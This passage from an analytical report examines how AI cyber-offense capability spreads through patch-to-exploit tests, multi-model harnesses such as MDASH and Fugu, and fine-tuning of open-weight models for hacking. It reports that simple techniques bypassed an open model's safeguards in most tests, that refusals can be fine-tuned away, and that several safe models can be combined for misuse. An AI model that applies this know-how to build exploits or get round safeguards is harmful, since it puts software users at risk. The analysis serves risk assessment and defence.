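Mythos Preview's success rate on these patches was 44% for Firefox and 38% for Windows, compared with 11% and zero for Anthropic's best public model. An ordinary customer would probably have done worse with the public model, since its safeguards would have been on. But the test didn't include other companies' models, so Mythos Preview's advantage over the best public model from any company may have been smaller.

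### Epoch AI's test of an open-weight model

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, published at the end of October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had released in August. The set-up was meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version came out, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release. The model then worked alone in an offline copy of the environment, choosing which fixes to study and how to attack.

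The goal was to build a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. In a real attack, the file could hold saved passwords or the cookies that keep a user logged in. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took about 12. The computing cost was about $1,000 per version.

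The $1,000 price excludes preparation; Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would not need that environment but might need some of the trial and error. So $1,000 is a fair estimate for another attack once the method works, but it is too low for a beginner's first attack.

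Published fixes alone were also not enough to break into the newest versions. KIberblick reports that those attacks combined a flaw revealed by a recent fix with a separate, unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found again in every attempt. Several of the six successes relied on the same unpublished flaw, so they are not six independent tests. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. It is unknown whether similar attacks still work, but the researchers expect them to be substantially harder.

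The repeated discovery casts doubt on the usual way of reporting flaws, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and waits up to 90 days before going public. One assumption behind this practice, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, is that probably no one else has found the flaw. If a model that anyone can download finds the same flaw in every attempt, other people using it may well find it during those 90 days.

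The same approach failed on Google's Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on that too. They don't treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But the failure does show that the Firefox result may not carry over to other well-defended software.

No provider's safeguards interfered, including Z.ai's. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, but say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience supports their finding.

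### What the two tests can say about each other

Six out of six looks better than eight out of 18, but the two results count different things.

| | Mythos Preview on Firefox | Mythos Preview on Windows | GLM-5.3 on Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One chosen patch at a time | One chosen patch at a time | All public changes, with a free choice |
| Target | JavaScript engine alone | Kernel, from an account with few privileges | Full browser |
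| Success | Reading a protected file | Full control of the machine | A web page that steals a file |
| Result | 8 of 18 patches | 8 of 21 patches | 6 of 6 releases |

GLM-5.3 could pick the easiest fix and ignore the rest. Suppose each release exposed ten usable fixes and a model had a 20% chance of exploiting each, independently of the others. It would break into a given release 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and into all six about half the time, while failing on four patches out of five. However, GLM-5.3 had to recognise the security fixes among ordinary changes and bypass the protections of a complete browser, and Mythos Preview had to do neither. These tests therefore can't establish which model had the harder task.

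Epoch AI's test establishes that an open-weight model can build a complete, damaging exploit with the help of published fixes. Mantell and Stewart reasonably describe the result as evidence that advanced cyber capabilities are spreading, but it is not evidence that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview.

Other figures suggest that GLM-5.3 isn't as good as the later Mythos 5 at building exploits. Z.ai reported ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The two were almost level on CyberGym, where Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Z.ai has little reason to understate its own model's performance, so the 24-point gap in exploit-building is probably real.

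A matched test would give both models the same starting information and the same patches, all published after both models' training data ended. Both would attack the full browser with safeguards off, and the same grader would apply the same definition of success. NIST reports that government tests with ExploitBench already give every model identical tasks, but a patch-gap test should also make the models work out for themselves which patches fix security flaws.

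The budget is harder to match because equal token limits and equal spending can favour different models, so it would be best to report results under both. Each model should also have a harness that suits it. A third group of runs without the patches would show how much the patches help, which matters because GLM-5.3 found one of the flaws without them.

The test would need more than the 18 patches in Anthropic's. If one model could exploit 44% of patches and the other 22%, testers would need about 70 patches per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each model got a different set. They would need fewer if both models got the same patches, but 18 would probably still be too few.

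### How fast an exploit has to be

A slower model can be almost as useful to an attacker if the patch gap is long. The median gap for the Firefox patches in Anthropic's test was 19 days. An exploit that took one hour to build would have been usable for nearly all of that time, and one that took 48 hours would have been usable for 17 days. Mythos Preview's speed would have given the attacker only about two more days.

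The speed at which attackers can build an exploit matters more when updates are frequent. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If every fix went out in the next weekly update, it would be public for an average of 3.5 days before release. An exploit that took 12 hours to build would then be usable for about three days on average, and one that took 48 hours for about 1.8 days. Digital Today reports that attackers have already used some flaws within 10 to 20 hours of disclosure, so even a weekly schedule leaves them time.

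Many other products get fixes much more slowly. Phone operating systems and router firmware often take weeks or months, and medical devices and industrial control systems may have to wait for scheduled maintenance. Against these targets, the restricted model's main advantage would be that it can exploit flaws the open-weight model cannot exploit at all.

Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, release them faster, and avoid publishing several fixes at once for flaws that an attacker could combine. Secrecy helps only until the update comes out, because an attacker can then compare the compiled programs from before and after it, as Mythos Preview did with Windows. Ament and colleagues have not tested whether open-weight models can also work from compiled programs.

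## Systems that combine several models

In the Firefox test by Ament and colleagues, one model had to choose which fixes to study, find the other flaw it needed and build the exploit. An attacker could instead split the work among several models, each weaker than Mythos. Microsoft and Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, offer systems that split work this way, and both companies say their systems match or beat Mythos Preview on published tests. If a combination could do everything Mythos can, an attacker would not need to steal Mythos or wait for an equally good open-weight model.

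### How a combination can beat its parts

Two models may miss different flaws, so together they can find more than either finds alone. Suppose each finds 60% of the flaws in a program. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 16% of the flaws (0.4 × 0.4), and together they find 84%. But suppose the second model misses 70% of the flaws the first one missed, because the same kinds of flaw are hard for both. Both then miss 28% (0.4 × 0.7), and together they find 72%, so adding the second model gains 12 percentage points instead of 24. If the two models miss exactly the same flaws, there is no gain.

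The gain from adding a second model is the share of flaws the first model misses, multiplied by the chance that the second model finds one of those. When a task is far beyond every model in the group, that chance is close to zero, so pooling their results achieves almost nothing.

How models work together also affects how similar their mistakes are. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes orchestration collapse, in which the first model to work on a task sets the direction and the others follow it. Several different models can then end up with nearly the same blind spots as one. Sakana's system therefore hides each model's work from the others unless the plan calls for sharing it.

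Models with different strengths can succeed more often by dividing a task than by each attempting all of it. Suppose one model finds a flaw 80% of the time but can exploit it only 20% of the time, and another has the opposite rates. Each completes 16% of attacks alone (0.8 × 0.2), and if both try separately, at least one succeeds about 29% of the time. If the first model finds the flaw and the second exploits it, they succeed 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark in which models find flaws and then repair them, reports uneven strengths like these in GPT-5.2-Codex, which was the best at finding flaws but had a lower overall score because it was weaker at repairing them.

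A cheap, weaker model can also do the searching while a stronger one checks the results. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, and examining one costs $0.50 with the strong model and $0.01 with the weak one. Examining them all with the strong model would cost $5,000. If the weak model examines them all and flags 5% for the strong model to check, the total is $350 ($100 for the search and $250 for the checks), or 7% as much. However, the strong model checks only what the weak one flags. If the weak model missed 30% of the flaws, the system can find at most 70%, however good the strong model is.

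For flaws that cause a crash, running the program is a better check than any model's assessment. A system can therefore accept many bad suggestions from weak models and discard them with little effort. This also helps when models are pooled, because their false alarms add up along with their real finds.

### A pair of open-weight models

There is some direct evidence that open-weight models have different blind spots. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) describes ten scenarios in which a model had to find and exploit a vulnerability on its own. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.1 but approached the scenarios differently. Lebovic took the better of the two models' results in each scenario, and the combined scores matched those of Claude Opus 4.7, a leading closed model at the time. A full run cost $3.57 with the DeepSeek model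 and $129.24 with Opus.

Taking the better result is fair for break-ins, because an attacker can see which attempt worked. But the pair had two attempts at each scenario while Opus had one, and a second attempt can help even when the same model makes it. Lebovic would also have needed to run GLM-5.1 twice on each scenario to separate the benefit of a different approach from the benefit of a second try. The comparison still favours the pair on cost, because one Opus run cost as much as 36 DeepSeek runs.

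Lebovic argues that cyber benchmarks understate what open-weight models can do because they rarely test combinations of models. AISI's estimates of a 4 to 7 month lag come from testing each open-weight model by itself. The lag could be shorter for someone who combines several, though closed models can be combined too.

### Microsoft's MDASH

On 12 May 2026, Microsoft announced a system codenamed MDASH that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. Several of its builders came from Team Atlanta, which had won an automated bug-finding competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. MDASH has more than 100 agents, each a model with its own instructions, tools and stopping rule. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, the system has five stages.

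1. The system indexes the code and studies past changes to work out which parts an attacker could reach.
2. Agents called auditors search those parts and report possible flaws with their evidence.
3. Other agents argue for and against each report.
4. The system merges reports that describe the same flaw.
5. Where the kind of flaw allows it, further agents construct an input that should trigger the flaw and run the program on it.

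In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, who leads the work, says that most of the agents look for one kind of flaw each because an agent that has to look for every kind at once gets distracted. A general agent also runs every time and catches more than half of all the bugs, mostly shallow ones.

The debate imitates what happens when a researcher reports a bug. One agent plays the software's developer, who tends to reply that the program is working as intended, and another plays someone who wants to exploit the flaw. If they can't agree, the system marks the report as less certain and checks it more thoroughly.

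MDASH combines models in all the ways described above. One leading model does the hardest reasoning, cheaper distilled models do much of the debating, and a second leading model provides an independent assessment.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce 1,507 known flaws from descriptions | 88.45%, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview |
| Private driver with planted flaws | 21 of 21 found, with no false positives |
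| Old versions of Windows' logging driver | 96% of 28 past flaws found |
| Old versions of Windows' networking driver | 7 of 7 past flaws found |
| Windows networking and login code | 16 new vulnerabilities, four of them critical |

The 16 new vulnerabilities are the strongest result, because nobody knew the answers in advance. An attacker could reach most of them over a network without a password. One flaw involved code in six files, and the best evidence for it was that another part of the program handled the same situation correctly. But Microsoft's security researchers worked with the system and had the Windows source code, which most attackers lack. Kim describes support for programs without source code as future work.

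The driver with planted flaws is a good test of whether a system can reason about unfamiliar code, because Microsoft has never published it. Microsoft uses the driver to interview security researchers, so a good candidate can presumably find the flaws in a limited time.

The tests on past Windows flaws are harder to interpret. Microsoft built the specialised agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, and doesn't say whether it left out the 35 flaws in the test. Its engineers wrote an add-on that can construct log files for the logging driver, and they credit it with part of the 96% score. The networking driver test had only seven cases, so its perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%. Microsoft warns that these results don't predict how many future flaws the system will find.

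The lead over Mythos Preview on CyberGym is about 80 tasks, too many to attribute to chance, but its practical meaning is less clear. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that the benchmark no longer separates the best systems well. Some of the remaining failures come from mismatches between the descriptions, the official patches and the scoring, so a higher score may partly reflect better adaptation to the benchmark. depthfirst sells its own security tools, but Microsoft's analysis of MDASH's failures supports the point, because in some of them the system had reproduced the flaw but submitted the input in the wrong format.

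Because CyberGym uses only known flaws, the five-point lead is also weak evidence that MDASH is better than Mythos at finding unknown ones. Epoch AI noted in June that the best models had little room left to improve on any benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

### Which models did the work

Microsoft said in May that it had used generally available models. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) gives the best configuration before the summer as GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex, all OpenAI models. If the May tests used the same three, MDASH beat Mythos Preview's score with models that were released earlier and were weaker on their own.

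That supports part of the critics' case, because models anyone could buy, run in a good harness, were at least as good as Mythos Preview at reproducing known flaws. But GPT-5.4 was one of the best models on sale that spring, so the result does not show that weak models are enough. An attacker who wanted to copy MDASH would have to use closed models and face their safeguards, or replace them with open-weight models and accept an unknown loss of performance.

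Safeguards on each closed model only partly address this. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse several models together even when each model is safe by itself. They first posted the study in June 2024, so the models they tested are several generations old, and the effect may be larger or smaller today.

Building such a system takes expertise and money. Team Atlanta used more than 100 billion tokens on a single OpenAI model during the two-year DARPA competition. But all seven finalists published their systems, so an attacker could build on them.

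MDASH also stops once it has proved that a flaw exists, so its results are evidence about finding and confirming flaws. Mythos Preview's largest lead, however, was in exploiting them. Microsoft quotes Kim as saying that his team now wants to automate the step from a proven flaw to a working exploit.

### A small specialised model inside MDASH

In late July, Microsoft introduced MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which it had trained for MDASH. The model has 137 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion at a time, which makes it cheap to run. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that the model replaced 80% of the models in MDASH and that MDASH's CyberGym score rose from 88.4% to 95.95%. Suleyman and Gallot write that it can handle up to 90% of tasks, while GPT-5.4 handles the hardest 10%, and that this halves the cost.

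Judging by the saving, the 90% of tasks moved to a very cheap model probably make up much less than 90% of the work. If every task had previously cost the same, moving that many would have cut the bill by much more than half. Either the tasks left to GPT-5.4 are unusually expensive, or cheap models were already doing many of the others. In both cases, the system still needs a frontier model for the hardest part of the job.

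Microsoft clarified in August that the 95.95% counts any input that crashes the program, even if a different flaw causes the crash. The score is 90.4% when at least one of the submitted inputs must trigger the right flaw, and 86.3% when the system must choose a single input to submit.

The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* put the lead over Mythos at 12 points, but it is only about three on the strictest measure. Even that comparison is uncertain, because CyberGym introduced the single-input rule in July, three months after Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's score. Microsoft also has not said which measure produced the 88.45% score in May, so part of the apparent improvement since then may come from switching measures.

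Tested alone with a simple harness, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash solved no tasks in any of the three parts of ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview had solved 157 of 898. Refusals may partly explain this, since Microsoft trained the model not to carry out offensive tasks and set its safeguards cautiously. The model did score 0.314 on CVEBench, which tests whether a model can exploit real flaws in web applications. Still, a model that does most of the routine work in a bug-finding system may be of little use for building exploits by itself.

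### How much the harness contributes

Microsoft concludes from its experience with MDASH that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input". Its results cannot establish this, because it did not publish scores for the same models outside MDASH. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) similarly says that builders of bug-finding systems credit the harness with much of the performance, but that earlier studies had not isolated its contribution or checked whether it depends on the model.

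An ablation tests this directly by removing part of a system to see how much the result depends on it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports one with a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) on a program with nine planted flaws. With the full harness, the system found all nine. After the researchers switched off their hand-prepared starting material, a set of pattern-matching rules, and a step that tidied up the answers, the same model found no flaw that a crash could confirm.

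The nine successes were therefore due almost entirely to the harness, much of which was human knowledge written down in advance. That knowledge may not carry over to a program the harness's designers have never studied. The experiment also used only one target, and its designers present it as a case study.

Niels Provos, a veteran security engineer, made a more realistic comparison by running different models in the same harness. Provos had written the faulty code behind one of Mythos's best-known finds, which was added to OpenBSD in 1998. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes the harness. One agent keeps a journal of the investigation and decides which specialised agent should work next, without reading the code itself. The specialised agents form a theory about a flaw and test it by running code.

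When Provos switched the system to GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, and changed nothing else, it found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library and produced an input that confirmed the flaw. GLM-5.1 used an average of 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Its tokens were cheaper, so an investigation cost roughly the same as with Sonnet ($30) and far less than with Opus ($150).

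This is good evidence that a weaker model can make up for a mid-sized gap in capability with more attempts. However, Provos switched to Opus 4.7 to work out how serious the flaw was, and guided it by hand. He described it as the stronger model for analysis of that depth. A smaller model, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5, could not operate the harness at all, so the title's "any model" is an exaggeration. The OpenBSD result is weaker evidence than the new flaw because Provos pointed the system at code he already knew was faulty, and the confirmation needed some manual steering.

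Other comparisons support the same conclusion but change more than one thing at a time. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested how well systems find a type of missing permission check that lets one user open another user's records. The scores combine the share of flaws found with the share of reports that were correct. GLM-5.2 with only a prompt scored 39%, Claude Code scored 32%, and Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. The purpose-built system's lead over GLM-5.2 was at least twice GLM-5.2's lead over Claude Code. However, Semgrep sells the purpose-built system, and the comparison does not show how GLM-5.2 would have performed inside it.

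eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* cites a test by the company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while Claude Opus in Graphistry's own harness solved 35. Since both the model and the harness differed, the seven extra successes cannot be credited to either one.

SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* comes closest to claiming that a small model can do the work of a larger one. SRLabs ran a Qwen model that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time on a laptop. With the right harness, the model reported about as many findings in two applications as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. But its findings may include more false alarms or less serious flaws. SRLabs found that local models worked best when combined with frontier models in the cloud.

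### Sakana's claim for Fugu Ultra

Sakana AI went further than Microsoft and built a model whose main job is to direct other models. In June 2026, its *Sakana Fugu* said that Fugu Ultra, the stronger version, stood "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, neither of which was among the models it directed. The launch came soon after the US government cut off access to Anthropic's models, and Sakana AI presented its system as a way to get similar performance without depending on one supplier.

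Fugu Ultra reads a request and writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a piece of the work, the model that should do it, and which earlier results that model may see. Fugu Ultra could choose from models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. During training, it received no points for a plan the software could not read, half a point for a readable plan that led to a wrong answer, and a full point for a right answer. From these rewards, it could learn which model to use for which kind of work.

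In one task, Fugu Ultra had GPT-5.5 set up a server. GPT-5.5 reported that the server was working, and Fugu Ultra then had Opus 4.8 look for problems. Opus found that the test had reached a leftover server by mistake. A model with different blind spots can catch this kind of error.

On the 11 benchmarks in Sakana AI's technical report, Fugu Ultra beat the best of the three models on seven, tied on one and did worse on three. Its average lead across all 11 was modest, at about 1.5 percentage points. The largest gains, of four to five points, were mostly in programming. Even a small average lead is useful, because a user without Fugu Ultra would have to know in advance which of the three models was best for each task.

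None of the 11 benchmarks was a dedicated cybersecurity test, so the June results provide almost no evidence that Fugu Ultra could replace Mythos for hacking. The comparison was also uneven because Sakana used its rivals' published scores, which came from different set-ups. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) reports that several early users found Fugu Ultra slow and less capable than Fable 5 in practice. They liked it better for reviewing code, where it was roughly level with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

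Sakana followed in July with a version for security work. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports 86.9% on CyberGym, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview, which supports a claim that the two are equally good at reproducing known flaws. Sakana also says that models without the right harness produce false positives and that companies need human experts as well. Only applicants approved by Sakana can use Fugu-Cyber, so this combination of models is itself restricted.

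The original Fugu Ultra also relied on closed models from other companies, which could stop supplying them. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* describes version 2.0 as using a pool of open and specialised models that does not depend on any individual proprietary frontier model. Version 2.0 had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, but those five do not test hacking either, and one of them is Sakana's own. If Sakana published cyber results for this version, they would be much more relevant to attackers than the June results, because attackers could assemble a similar pool from models they can download.

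### Whether the same harness would lift the restricted model

Vetted users can also run Mythos in a more elaborate harness, so comparing a combination of weaker models with Mythos in a simple harness understates the advantage those users have. Microsoft, a launch partner in Glasswing, says that replacing one model with another in MDASH means changing a single setting, so it could in principle run MDASH with Mythos. The Decoder expected that Fugu would probably score higher if it could call on Anthropic's restricted models.

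A good harness would narrow the gap only if it helped weaker models more than stronger ones. Suppose a harness prevents half of each model's failures. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would rise to 70%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would rise to 90%. The gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 20.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models gain less from harnesses. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a harness for testing networks, cites earlier work in which an added layer of software improved smaller models' attacks on several machines. It also suggests that models may soon do much of the planning that harnesses now do for them. PentesterLab (2026) reports that the company Winfunc, which used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six vulnerabilities in the NGINX web server, is already removing parts of its harness because newer models need less guidance.

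But the weakest models may gain nothing from a harness, as the distilled Qwen model gained nothing in Provos's test. A harness probably helps most with models that can follow a long procedure but cannot devise one, which was true of several open-weight models by late 2026. As these models improve, they will need the harness less, and an attacker will be able to get the same result with less engineering.

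There is little evidence on whether a harness could let weaker models match Mythos Preview at building exploits. Microsoft and Sakana have reported CyberGym scores for their combined systems but no scores on ExploitBench or ExploitGym. Only one rival entry gained full control of any ExploitBench target. It used a proprietary harness and was still far behind Mythos Preview.

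## Fine-tuning a weaker model for cyber work

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas a harness changes only what surrounds the model. An attacker with enough hardware and suitable training examples can fine-tune any open-weight model. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, often with little loss of ability. Removing refusals doesn't make the model better at hacking, though, and it is harder to determine how much skill further training can add.

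### What further training can add

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate records of successful work. In reinforcement learning, the model tries each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese phone maker's latest models, describes a common version. The model makes 16 attempts at a task, and training weights each attempt by its score minus the group's average. If four attempts succeed (scoring 1) and twelve fail (scoring 0), the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25.

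If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds one time in ten will have at least one success in 81% of groups (1 − 0.9¹⁶). That falls to 15% for a model that succeeds one time in 100, and to under 2% for one in 1,000. Reinforcement learning can therefore train a model to do routinely what it already does occasionally, but it is a poor way to teach a model something it never gets right.

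Worked examples can supply some of what a weaker model lacks, although small models do not always learn from them. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) describes how a seven-person team fine-tuned open-weight models for hacking. Detailed reasoning from mid-level models transferred well. The terse reasoning typical of the strongest models did not transfer reliably to models with fewer than about 300 billion parameters, probably because it skips steps that a smaller model cannot fill in.

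Long tasks are also hard to teach because one score at the end does not show which of several hundred actions went wrong. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) suggests rewarding intermediate progress that a program can verify, such as making the target fail in the intended way.

### Why much security work suits automatic checking

Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of tasks and an easy, reliable way to score them. Reproducing known flaws meets both conditions. Xiaomi gave its models a project and a description of a flaw, and asked them for an input that triggers the flaw. OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically tests open-source software, has recorded tens of thousands of confirmed flaws to train on.

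Scoring has to be specific because a complex program may have dozens of ways to crash besides the intended one. If the check accepted any crash, training would reward the model for finding the easiest one. Xiaomi therefore required the right type of crash in the right place, which a simple program can check with the same result every time.

Exploit-building is somewhat harder to score. *ExploitGym* (2026), for example, uses an AI judge to decide whether an exploit used the intended flaw or an easier one. Attacks on whole networks are easy to score, but practising them can take many more tokens. Xiaomi's training attempts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, while AISI allowed up to 100 million for one run on its simulated company network. A full-length run would use as many tokens as about 700 to 900 of Xiaomi's attempts, if both organisations count tokens the same way.

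### OpenAI's worst-case test in 2025

In August 2025, before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an expert attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

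For hacking, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, using OpenAI's own training software, then tested it on professional-level challenges and five simulated networks. Its score on the challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. On the networks, every model in the comparison scored zero unless it got hints. The researchers also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and having it pick the best of several possible next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points.

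Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools and dropped promising approaches too early. It had already been trained extensively as a general agent, and training on a few hundred puzzles added little. Removing refusals did not help either, because gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model fell short of "High" cyber capability, OpenAI's threshold for serious concern. That was reasonable reassurance about gpt-oss, but it is much weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training set was small and contained no unknown flaws in real software, and that they used only a simple harness.

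### What small teams have achieved

Around the same time, academic groups that started from weaker models reported more encouraging results. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), models trained on just 486 records of successful attempts beat strong baselines by up to 9.9% on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) attributed open models' weakness partly to poor planning and tool use, but more to a shortage of good training data.

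An attacker with very little computing power may have better options than changing a model's weights. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) compared several ways for an attacker to use eight hours on one high-end NVIDIA chip and found that repeatedly refining the model's instructions had the most potential.

Li and colleagues assembled more than 92,000 security environments, about 350 times as many tasks as OpenAI had used, and trained on 164,269 records of attempts. Some of those records came from stronger models, so the gains are partly due to distillation. The table gives success rates before and after training on CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) and on three pooled sets of capture-the-flag challenges.

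| Starting model | CyberGym | Capture-the-flag |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 9.8% → 51.3% | 33.2% → 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5% → 63.2% | 45.5% → 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 29.1% → 50.1% | 28.3% → 40.1% |

These gains are real, and training also improved how the model worked. Before training, the 35-billion-parameter model submitted more than one answer in 24.5% of the cases the team examined, often using the checker's replies to guide its search. After training, it did so in 3.5% of cases and solved more cases.

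But none of the three models reached either of the top two tiers on ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Chrome's V8 engine. The team then trained a fourth model, with 125 billion parameters, specifically to build exploits. Its score for partial progress rose from 13% to 19%, and it reached the third tier on two flaws but never gained full control. The training data for the first three models had already included exploit tasks, so unfamiliarity is not the only explanation. Building exploits was probably too far beyond what models of this size could already do.

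Other kinds of training have unpredictable effects on cyber performance. Li and colleagues compared two models that other developers had made from the same Qwen model, mainly by training it for coding. On one set of capture-the-flag challenges, the original model scored 19.7%, while the two modified models scored 23.4% and 4.8%.

A test on tasks kept out of training can still overstate how widely a skill applies. *Mastermind* (2026), for example, trains a planning model on 260 CyberGym tasks and tests it on 200 different ones. Using separate tasks guards against memorised answers, but every task still involves reproducing a known flaw.

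Two larger open-weight models outscored Li and colleagues' best model on CyberGym with no extra work. In the same harness, Li and colleagues measured 70.7% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and 82.9% for Kimi K3, compared with 63.2% for their own model. An attacker who wanted only the highest score would have done better to download one of the larger models. Fine-tuning a small model still makes sense for someone who needs it to run cheaply or on modest hardware.

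### GLM-5.3: the same base model, trained further

Z.ai had much more success by starting with a stronger model. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since both versions use the same base model. Comparing the two is therefore a fairly good test of how much a well-funded laboratory can improve a model without training a new base model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
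|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 tasks solved | 105 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 tasks solved | 130 of 869 |

GLM-5.2 improved most at building exploits, where the small models had barely improved. It could already solve a few ExploitGym tasks, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on. It also had little room left to improve on CyberGym.

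Within two hours, GLM-5.3 solved 12% of the ExploitGym tasks, about two-thirds of the 17.5% Mythos Preview solved in April. The comparison is rough because Z.ai used a slightly smaller set of tasks and adjusted the time limit for each model's speed. Small differences on CyberGym are also uncertain. Z.ai put GLM-5.3 4.5 points ahead of Kimi K3, but Li and colleagues, who ran both models themselves, put Kimi K3 2.3 points ahead.

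According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai got these results by applying the training recipe for GLM-5.2 to a larger and more varied set of tasks, including long software-engineering jobs. Staff could not build enough practice environments, so AI agents built many of them. A separate grading agent scored the work, and its verdict counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

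Z.ai deliberately included security tasks in the model's training, but according to its model card, cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. The model also improved at long tasks in general, with its score on SWE-Marathon, a test of extended programming, rising from 19.4% to 42.5%. So post-training can improve a model's ability to sustain long tasks, but Z.ai used broad practice on many kinds of work, which OpenAI's 264 puzzles could not provide.

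Because of these abilities, Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks while selected partners tested the model and the company strengthened its safeguards. That is shorter than the 19-day median patch gap in Anthropic's Firefox test, so defenders had little time to fix anything. GLM-5.2, the starting point for the model, had been public since June, and another laboratory with similar resources could have trained it further in the meantime. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were out. The model was later downloaded about 410,000 times in a single month, according to its download page.

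### What a few million dollars bought Xiaomi

Developers rarely publish post-training costs, but Xiaomi reported spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Security tasks made up 4% of the training mix. If they cost as much on average as the other tasks, the security training cost roughly $104,000 for Pro and $36,000 for Flash.

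| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (corrected by Xiaomi) | 40.0% | 95.1% | 94.0% | not reported |
| ExploitBench | 16.6% | 25.3% | 47.9% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | 0.2% | 6.0% | 17.8% | 28.4% |

CyberGym is close to the exercise the models had practised, and both new models scored near the maximum on it. Flash was slightly ahead of Pro on CyberGym, but Pro did three times as well as Flash on ExploitGym. A high score on the practised skill is therefore a poor predictor of performance on the next, more advanced skill, which seems to depend more on the size and quality of the underlying model.

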